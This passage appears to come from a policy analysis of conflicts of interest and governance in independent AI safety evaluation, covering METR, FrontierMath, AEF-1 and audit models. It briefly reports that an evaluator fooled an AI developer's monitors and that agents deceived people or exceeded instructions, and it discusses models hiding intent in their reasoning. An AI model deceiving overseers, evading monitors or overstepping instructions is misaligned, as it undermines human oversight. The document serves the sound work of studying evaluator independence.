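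METR's reports to donors also show how an audience can affect emphasis. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the pilot as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. It does not mention that companies could withdraw silently or redact information. METR disclosed both terms in a footnote to the public report's executive summary, where it also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Charities usually put their achievements first when they write to supporters, and METR's main conclusions are the same in both documents. But a donor who read only the *Progress Report* would have an incomplete idea of how independent the assessment was.

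After the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluators, Joe Bak-Coleman examined the funders and staff of its twelve member organisations in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities set up organisations that claim to be independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He allows for a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT).

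Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" were funded by a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their investments into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust it. He says his map of the connections is not exhaustive, and he used AI extensively to make it.

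The map helps show where conflicts might exist, but it does not measure their strength. An investor in an AI company who gives to a pooled fund that supports METR among many others has little control over what METR's report says, and more influence over which evaluators exist at all. The oil comparison also leaves out that many of the donors say AI could cause a catastrophe, so they expect a worrying report even though their investments give them a reason to want a reassuring one.

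Taking fees from developers is the main alternative to donations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work, and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Readers can at least see the incentive a fee creates and know whom it favors. Finding out whether the source of the money matters in practice would require comparing fee-paid and donor-funded evaluators on the same model, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

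### The FrontierMath episode

Late disclosure of a funder damaged trust in a well-known benchmark in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of its problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement.

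In January 2025 critics complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was keeping some back as a holdout set.

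FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematical capability, and OpenAI had a reason to want a high score. In a safety evaluation that tests whether a model can help build a weapon, a developer that wants reassurance would prefer a low score, and could use early access to the questions to train the model to refuse them.

The episode proves that disclosure came late, but not that OpenAI's funding or access distorted the score. Epoch AI's own test of the public o3 in April 2025 gave about 10%, which looked suspicious beside OpenAI's 25%. But the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

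The holdout set allows a better test. Suppose a model solves 25% of the problems its developer has seen but only 5 of 50 equally difficult hidden ones. A model with a true solve rate of 25% would solve five or fewer of the hidden problems less than 1% of the time, so the gap would be strong evidence that the developer's access had inflated the score.

Epoch AI now publishes the larger donations it receives. Its *Funders* page lists $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, both from Coefficient Giving. That foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. METR's pilot used a benchmark that Epoch AI helped develop, so its readers can look up who funds Epoch AI, but they still have to decide whether the foundation's convictions matter.

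### Staff who change employers

Someone who leaves an AI company to join an evaluator may keep friends there, own shares in it, or find its explanations persuasive because they are familiar. The prospect of a future job at a company can influence an evaluator as much as a past one. Barnes writes that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies on pay to hire people who might otherwise work for them. Many of METR's researchers could therefore probably get a job at a company they assess, and might not want to make enemies there.

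Leaving can also make people more critical. Barnes openly criticized OpenAI while she worked there, and people who resign over safety may expect the worst of their former employer. Readers can use a list of past jobs to look for possible bias, but they can't tell from it whether that bias is for or against the former employer.

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, for Axios, that METR had recently recruited from Anthropic. Other career moves link evaluators to one another and to their donors. Bak-Coleman points to Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was previously a founding adviser at the evaluator Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Hedley also co-founded the Forecasting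 Research Institute, which brought worried and sceptical forecasters together in 2023.

Connections between evaluators reduce the value of a second opinion. If three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If their mistakes all come from a shared assumption, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation that there is no serious fault.

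Reviewers can also become attached to a document they have helped improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses that a few METR staff had commented informally, as individuals, on earlier drafts of Anthropic's report. Anthropic then addressed many of METR's formal objections. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. This feedback improved Anthropic's report, but it also meant that METR was partly assessing its own contribution.

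An evaluator could test for loyalty by having staff with and without ties to a company rate the same claims separately before discussing them. Suppose former Anthropic employees accept 16 of 20 claims in Anthropic's risk report and the other staff accept 11. The former employees might be loyal, better informed or more lenient in general. If they accept no more of the claims in OpenAI's report than the others do, general leniency is a poor explanation. To separate loyalty from knowledge, the evaluator would have to ask the former employees for their reasons and see whether the others found them convincing.

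### Marriage, friendship and effective altruism

Critics have attacked some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their links to AI companies and to effective altruism. Members of this movement try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

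The reply shows that the investigator's spouse did not sit on the board during the investigation. A reader might still ask when OpenAI first discussed the appointment with Christiano, because people usually talk about such positions before accepting them. Curi reports nothing to suggest that the marriage affected the findings.

METR's written policy for cases like this, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, requires staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and what the person contributed. They must then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published those details. METR also promises to disclose in its reports on companies any conflicts it cannot mitigate.

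METR has to guess how an outsider would react. This is difficult because people in a small field, where colleagues date, marry and share offices, may stop noticing connections that would surprise anyone else. Bak-Coleman thinks the wider network might fail METR's own test. A few people with no links to the field could help check this guess by reading the written disclosures and saying whether they trusted the assessment less.

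Shared convictions are harder to disclose than a marriage. Colleagues with similar beliefs may agree so easily on which risk matters, or on what counts as "plausible", that they don't notice they have made a choice. Their forecasts could reveal a bias. In May, METR wrote that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. One wrong forecast would prove very little, but if an evaluator made twenty such forecasts and nearly all of them overstated what AI systems went on to do, its convictions would be a likely explanation.

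### Too friendly or too alarmed?

Critics charge that evaluators are too close to the industry and that they are too worried about AI, but these biases would lead to opposite errors. An evaluator that wants to please a developer would tend to understate danger, for example by accepting weak safeguards or counting only the clearest violations. An evaluator that is too worried would tend to overstate it, perhaps by counting every ambiguous transcript or calling a remote possibility plausible. If a critic treats every mild report as proof of closeness to the industry and every severe report as proof of alarmism, no result could contradict the critic's view.

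One organisation could have both biases if it exaggerated the danger from AI in general while going easy on each company. Companies might like such reports, which would make their products sound powerful without blaming any one of them. METR's pilot has some of these features, since it warned about the whole industry and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But METR has also criticised Anthropic by name in several reviews, so the description fits only part of its work.

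The pilot's detailed findings do not fit either charge well. The METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort, a result Anthropic would not have wanted. METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when they had difficult tasks to complete. But it also reported two points that an alarmist would have had little reason to emphasise. It said that Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, and that METR knew of no agent, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

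### Is METR a check on Anthropic?

SE Gyges asked this question in the title of a September 2026 essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had earlier said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and two of those reviews show in some detail how it treats the company.

In the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Several concerned the chain of thought, because a model trained to make its written reasoning look harmless could hide its intentions. Anthropic first indicated that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

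METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would not have proposed the interviews.

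The second example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.

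Anthropic asked the five people who initially chose a higher answer what they meant, but did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied less risk. METR warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in Anthropic's summaries of these exchanges. It also criticised the survey's wording. Anthropic had told staff that their answers would help rule a higher danger level in or out, and had asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR made these criticisms while Anthropic had the power to veto the review.

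Yet METR, while criticising the argument, accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk is low in both reviews, and again in its review of the August report's section on automated research. This agreement is only weak evidence that METR is captured. If a captured reviewer would always agree, and an independent one would agree 90% of the time because the risk really is low, the independent reviewer would still agree three times in a row 73% of the time. Someone who started with a 50% suspicion that METR was captured should then raise it only to about 58%, before taking the criticisms into account.

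METR has therefore been a real check on Anthropic's arguments, because it could show that a justification was weak. It has had less opportunity to check Anthropic's decisions, since both reviews described here examined models Anthropic had already released. METR also could not make Anthropic delay a model or add a safeguard.

By METR's own account, its ties clearly affected how it ran the pilot. There is no documented case in which they changed one of its conclusions, but that is only modest reassurance, because most of the comparisons that could reveal such a change have not been made, and several would require confidential drafts.

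### Could people without ties do the work?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading AI companies are well suited to evaluating what models can do. METR's 2025 review supports the point about expertise, because a reviewer who knew little about how companies train reasoning models might never have asked about pressure on the chain of thought. Barnes likewise argues that METR needs people who understand current research because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of training.

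This is a good reason to include people with ties, but it does not show that the ties are harmless or that every task requires such people. Judging a company's safety case takes more inside knowledge than marking a transcript against a clear rubric. METR has also hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, so working at an AI company is not the only way to become qualified. Pay also explains some of the shortage. Barnes says that fundraising limits METR's recruitment, especially as AI companies' salaries rise. More donations would give METR more candidates to choose from, but would also make it more dependent on donors.

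Evaluators from outside the safety community have their own interests. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many evaluations neglect how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their answers vary with the prompt. These criticisms are useful, and they also help sell Booz Allen's services. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but some people doubt that such fierce competitors would agree.

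Government institutes depend less on donors, but they are not always separate from the other evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute partners with METR and funds it, so it would have some interest in defending METR's work if asked for a second opinion.

An initiator will find it easier to assemble a team whose members have different ties than one whose members have none. A former Anthropic researcher, a security contractor and a critic of effective altruism might all be biased, but they would be unlikely to overlook the same mistakes.

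## Which governance arrangements address the problem, and what do they miss?

Someone has to choose the people who run a safety study, pay them, and replace them if they do bad work. The standards and proposals for AI evaluation differ mainly in who does this, and they are mostly meant to keep a developer's money from influencing the result.

An initiator with no money at stake is a harder case. A professor might own no shares in an AI company, want no job at one, and fund her study with a university grant. She might also have argued in print for ten years that AI agents will learn to evade their monitors, and her study will test whether they can. A colleague who also has no financial stake might have argued for just as long that the danger is exaggerated, and want to run the same study. Rules about initiators' strong beliefs have to work for both researchers.

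### What evaluators promise under AEF-1

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. It dates from 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* web page of Transluce, the evaluator that founded and chairs the forum. Evaluators wrote the standard themselves. METR staff contributed to it, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, co-developed it. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators complete about their own work.

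Independence requires that the company whose system is being tested not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator need only disclose most other ties. The checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it states which in its public reports. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.

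SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the company will release. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge something important, it says so in its report.

The evaluator also chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its report. The report must describe the tests, the tools and settings, and the model versions the evaluator received. Companies can have confidential information removed, but SecureBio does not let them remove a result because it is unfavourable.

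These rules would help a coordinator resist a developer that wants a gentle report, but they do much less to limit the professor's influence. The rule against control applies only to the company that provides the system, so she could fund the coordinator, appoint its director and choose its scoring rules without breaking it. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, which could arguably include her published opinions. But the coordinator would have to decide for itself that a belief is a conflict, and if it agreed with her, it might treat her opinions only as expertise.

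### Bak-Coleman's list of gaps

After Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's funders and staff in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He read it and on 3 December published a second critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), in which he identifies five gaps.

Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of the conflicts of interest in an example he invented. In the example, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, and their father invests. The man gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is harsh.

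The checklist's clearest gap is in its question about employment, which covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. It misses someone who left last month or has an offer to start next month. During the November assessment of Anthropic, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with the company, and METR still answered "No". Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the pilot that assessed OpenAI, but the pilot's checklist does not mention the earlier job. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

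The rule against control also does not cover competitors of the developer being assessed. OpenAI could control the finances of an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held. A milder version of this may already have happened with Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

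The remaining gaps concern family and friends, the hope of future access, and donors who own undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers most of what its checklist question misses. The job discussions partly support this. Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosures, so a reader could find out about the tie. But a general duty works only if the evaluator recognises the conflict and chooses to mention it, and people are bad judges of their own conflicts. A question about the past four years and any pending offers would add one line to the form.

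None of the five gaps concerns beliefs, so even if the forum closed them all, the professor and her colleague would still truthfully answer "No" to every question. Bak-Coleman criticises the forum for ignoring the existing literature on conflicts of interest, and contrasts AEF-1 with the roughly one-page policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. That policy also lists personal rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs as possible sources of conflict. Medical editors have therefore had a rule for years that, at least on paper, covers the professor, but neither AEF-1's checklist nor Bak-Coleman's list of gaps includes one.

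### The September promises and the open letter

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company was "unilaterally committing" to this, and according to Charnock and colleagues, he considers it key to verifying that developers follow their own stated safety practices. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

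Both companies promised access but kept the choice of evaluator. Anthropic has chosen METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Because the commitments are unilateral, either company can end its own without the other's agreement. Anthropic does say that, to be independent, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

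Accenture shows how hard that condition is to apply. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI. That is an average of at least $200 million a year from each, or forty times the amount METR told donors it could use in 2026 to assess the whole industry. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and it could lose some of that work if its evaluators found the technology unsafe. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

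On 18 September, the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people had signed it at publication, and Transluce now says more than 200 have. The letter contains five minimum conditions.

| Condition in the letter | Does it concern money? | Does it concern differing viewpoints? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Yes: no company ownership, no other significant business with the company, no payment that depends on findings | No |
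| Several evaluation organisations with different expertise | No | Yes: companies should include differing viewpoints and let evaluators publish disagreements |
| Transparency about methods, access and terms | No | No |
| Protection from retaliation | Yes: funding should continue after an unflattering report; companies should not retaliate with lawsuits | No |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | No | No |

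The condition on retaliation adds to AEF-1 because an evaluator that knows its funding will continue after a harsh report has less reason to soften the report. Evaluators should also have direct contact with the company's board, so a manager who dislikes a finding can't keep the directors from hearing it.

Only the condition on differing viewpoints addresses the professor's case. If a company brought in both her and her colleague and let them publish their disagreement, readers would see how much the result depended on who interpreted it. But the company chooses whose viewpoints to include, and it could invite three organisations that share its general outlook and differ only on small points. The condition also doesn't require any of them to state what they expected to find.

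Judging by the signatories, real disagreement would be easy to find. They include Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that people should treat AI as a normal technology, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for predicting that AI could soon escape human control. The heads of several organisations that would do the evaluating also signed, and they have a commercial or professional interest in companies accepting the letter.

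### Who appoints, who pays, who can dismiss?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning these voluntary arrangements into a profession. Auditors with deep access to confidential information would verify developers' claims and judge their practices against standards. The lowest of the four proposed levels of assurance matches the best current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody can yet do.

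To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want a waiting period before auditors can join the companies they audit or company staff can join an auditor. They also want standard terms, so that companies can't choose the most lenient auditor. They recognise the risk in companies paying for their own audits, and call for research into other ways of paying. They propose that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the proposal's many co-authors are helping to design a market they already work in, as employees of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators.

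Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law, but the developers choose and pay their auditors.

The "auditor of auditors" would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board's rules require an accounting firm, before accepting an audit and every year afterwards, to give the client's audit committee a written description of every relationship that might reasonably be thought to affect the firm's independence. The committee consists of directors who take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. This committee, rather than the managers whose accounts are under review, appoints and pays the auditor and can dismiss it.

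AI evaluators could copy both parts. A written description would close most of Bak-Coleman's gaps, because it covers every relevant relationship, not just those on a fixed list. But a study across four developers has no single board to receive it, so the coordinator would have to send it to all four companies and publish it. Accounting firms list relationships with the client. The professor has none, so her description would be empty unless the rule covered opinions.

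Other proposals would change who pays for evaluations. A Tech Policy Press plan to fund independent assessments warns that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It says that safety claims rely entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they select. That is close to the truth for unreleased models but too strong as a general claim, since METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' help.

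With a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account and the fund's board hires the evaluators, so no single company can punish an evaluator by refusing to pay. But if the contributing companies appoint the board, an evaluator still has to please them as a group. If a foundation with a cause appoints it, the fund will tend to choose evaluators who share that cause. The convictions that need checking are then the board's rather than the evaluator's, and fewer people are likely to look for them there.

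Regulators could go further and assign evaluators themselves, instead of leaving developers to invite them, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Bak-Coleman points out that the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from the nuclear industry, which already works this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, and the plants cannot decline them. It recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry and moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years.

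An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who assigns auditors. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues had auditors assigned at random to some of the factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

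This is much stronger evidence than AI governance usually has, because factories were assigned to the new system at random. But the Gujarat auditors had misreported because of who paid them, and an inspector with a meter could prove them wrong. There is no comparable way to measure whether a company's safeguards are "adequate". Random assignment would also do little about a belief that most evaluators share, and a new evaluator every two years may well make the same assumptions as the last one.

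Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a model in which a government licenses private "independent verification organisations". A developer would choose and pay one of these verifiers, and would get some protection in lawsuits if it met the verifier's standards. Competition between verifiers could produce better tests faster than a regulator would. It could also reward leniency, since developers can switch verifiers. The main safeguard is the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence. Legal protection based on a lenient verifier's approval would protect AI companies more than people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could have this effect.

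The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning, with no government oversight, would leave the most power with the companies. Unless the founders give up the right to choose its leaders and set its budget, they could appoint, pay and dismiss the people who set the rules for their own models. The three companies know the technology well and could agree on common tests quickly. As rivals, they might also challenge measures that favour one of them, as Anthropic did when it criticised OpenAI's choice of pretraining loss, but their rivalry would not help with a danger that all three would prefer to play down.

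| Arrangement | Who appoints the coordinator or evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | What happens to the professor and her colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Donors, the evaluator or the developer | The developer, by ending access | The developer can invite one and leave out the other |
| Frontier AI auditing | The developer, under standard terms | Usually the developer, until someone finds a better model | The developer; an accrediting body could also end its career | Both pass every financial test |
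| Audit committee with written disclosures | Independent directors of the developer | The developer | The same directors | Both have nothing to disclose unless beliefs count |
| Pooled fund | The fund's board | Developers, donors or governments | The fund's board | The board may favour whichever of them it agrees with |
| Assignment by a regulator, with rotation | The regulator | Developers, through fees, or taxpayers | The regulator | Neither can choose a sympathetic coordinator |
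| Licensed verification organisations | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer can switch; the government can revoke the licence | Developers have a reason to prefer the colleague's view |
| Standards body planned by three developers | Its founders, unless they give up the right | Its founders, on the same condition | Its founders, on the same condition | The founders can adopt the colleague's framing and ignore hers |

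Assignment by a regulator limits the professor's influence the most, because she couldn't pick a coordinator who agrees with her. She could still choose the question, though, and the regulator's own opinions would have more influence, including any that come from its government's wish for its AI industry to win a race. The European Commission's AI Office has started to consider what should count as an independent evaluator. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

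### How vehicle makers and their regulator funded the same research

The Health Effects Institute, which studies the health effects of air pollution, deals with sponsors that have a stake in its findings. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle manufacturers set it up in 1980 and have typically each provided half of its core funding. The two sides often wanted opposite answers, because the EPA needed evidence that could justify limits on exhaust fumes and manufacturers had to pay for the equipment to meet those limits.

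An independent board governs the institute, and neither sponsor runs the research. The board's first chair was Archibald Cox, who had been the special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal. One committee selects and oversees the studies. A second committee, with different members and no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with them. The institute publishes results whichever sponsor they favour, and does not recommend policies.

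Its best-known test concerned a study it had not started. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. The EPA relied partly on this result when it proposed new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

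Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute appointed a panel of experts, which selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Krewski's team got access to the confidential data and to those of a much larger American Cancer Society study that had also linked pollution to deaths.

The team first checked the data against original records and repeated the published calculations. It found few errors and put the increase in the death rate at 28%, close to the original 26%. It then tried many alternative models, which the critics had said might make the effect disappear, but the link between particles and deaths remained in most of them. The team also reported findings that the original researchers had not emphasised. The link was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data sulphur dioxide was also associated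 with deaths and accounted for some of the apparent effect of particles.

Dockery and his colleagues were in much the same position as the professor. They had no obvious financial interest in showing that dirty air was deadly, but they had published a conclusion and their reputations depended on it. Disclosing their finances would have given critics no useful information. The reanalysis worked because people whose reputations did not depend on the answer chose the analysts, and because the analysts could try every reasonable alternative on the full data.

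The reanalysis confirmed that the result followed from the data, but could not prove that the particles caused the deaths. Some critics kept demanding that the EPA ignore studies with confidential data. Harvard agreed to the reanalysis under heavy political pressure, and an AI developer might refuse. The work took about three years, and a company would replace the AI model in question several times in that period.

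### Why the tobacco industry's council failed

The tobacco companies had also promised independent research. In January 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, they ran advertisements in hundreds of American newspapers announcing a research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Its scientific advisory board of outside researchers awarded grants to respectable universities. Judged only by its board and grants, it might have seemed as independent as the Health Effects Institute.

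Only tobacco companies funded the Council for Tobacco Research, and they kept control of the organisation around its scientific advisory board. Much of its grant money went to general research on how diseases develop, and relatively little to whether cigarettes cause them. Industry lawyers also selected "special projects" that the board did not review, often to support researchers who might help the companies in court. The council's leaders told the public for decades that nobody had proved cigarettes cause disease. The companies agreed to dissolve the council in their 1998 settlement with US states, and in 2006 a federal judge found that it had been part of a scheme to deceive the public.

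Both bodies had outside scientists, but the Health Effects Institute also had protections that the tobacco council lacked. Its sponsors had opposed interests and paid equal shares, so each had a reason to object if the other interfered. No sponsor could have a project bypass the scientific committees. Reviewers who had not chosen a study judged its results, and the institute stayed out of the policy argument.

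AI developers could copy the shared funding, but they would need a co-sponsor that wants a different answer than they do. Although Anthropic and OpenAI compete, neither gains if a study finds the whole industry's safeguards inadequate. A foundation worried about catastrophic risk could provide half of a fund and developers the other half, with neither on the board. The foundation would give its half out of conviction, and the developers would have good reason to watch how that money affected the framing of the studies.

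### Rules for an initiator who only has an opinion

The rules that help most with the professor concern what she believes and which decisions she controls. The simplest is a declaration of positions. Before anyone writes the protocol, she, the coordinator and the people who will interpret the results would each list what they have published on the question and state what they expect the study to find. A specific prediction, such as "I expect agents to evade the monitor in 40% of runs", is much more informative than "I'm concerned about AI", and the result can prove it wrong.

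Declarations are easy to make, but they can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins and earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers whose incentive was disclosed exaggerated more than those whose incentive was secret, and the people they advised did not correct for this enough. The advisers may have felt that the disclosure entitled them to exaggerate. The experiment tested financial incentives, so declaring a belief might not have the same effect, but the result is a good reason not to rely on declarations alone.

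Opposed advisers do more, because they can change the study. The coordinator can use their forecasts to check that they disagree. If the professor expects evasion in 40% of runs and her colleague expects it in 2%, they disagree about something the study can measure. An adviser who expects 35% barely disagrees with her, however sceptical they sound in public. The coordinator could pay both advisers the same fixed fee and let each add one test and one analysis to the registered plan. Neither should have a veto, because the side that expected to lose could then stop the study. This lighter version of an adversarial collaboration suits cases in which the two sides won't design the whole study together.

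Advisers with opposing views can still miss an assumption they share. If both the professor and her colleague think evasion of the monitor shows up in an agent's written reasoning, neither will propose a test for agents that evade it without writing about it.

A separate protocol committee takes decisions away from the initiator. The professor would propose the question and explain why it matters, and the committee would choose the measure, the threshold and the default conclusion. A rule Bak-Coleman describes would work well here. On American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology guideline panels, a member tied to a company with a competing product may discuss the recommendations concerned but not vote on them. The professor could argue for her measure and leave the room before the vote.

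Medicine has already extended such a rule to opinions. The American College of Chest Physicians decided to treat intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones in its 2012 guidelines on blood clots. It put a methods specialist without such conflicts in charge of each chapter. Under the rules, experts attached to a particular answer could contribute what they knew but could not take part in the final decision on it. AI evaluation could divide the work the same way, because it too has few experts and most of them have taken a position.

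Choosing committee members at random from the field would not make the committee balanced. If 70% of qualified researchers share the professor's worry, a random committee of five would have a worried majority about 84% of the time, and all five would be worried about 17% of the time. The coordinator has to seek out people with different forecasts and include some from neighbouring fields, such as computer security or statistics, who have no forecast to defend. Giving a minority view more than its share of seats is easier to justify on a committee that decides how to test a claim than on one that decides whether the claim is true.

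None of these rules will work if the professor can end the study when she dislikes where it is going. If she pays in monthly instalments, the coordinator knows that she could stop paying. Before the committee meets, she should therefore pay the whole cost into an account she can't withdraw from. Only a body she did not appoint should be able to dismiss the coordinator, and only for reasons written down in advance. The same terms should apply to a developer or foundation that starts a study.

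The committee also has to be in place before a study is proposed. If the coordinator starts looking for members after the professor makes her proposal, the model may be obsolete by the time the members agree on a threshold. A standing committee could approve a protocol within weeks. But its members' opinions would soon become known, and an initiator could delay a proposal until members likely to favor it were serving. Staggered fixed terms and a new forecast from every member for each study would make that harder.
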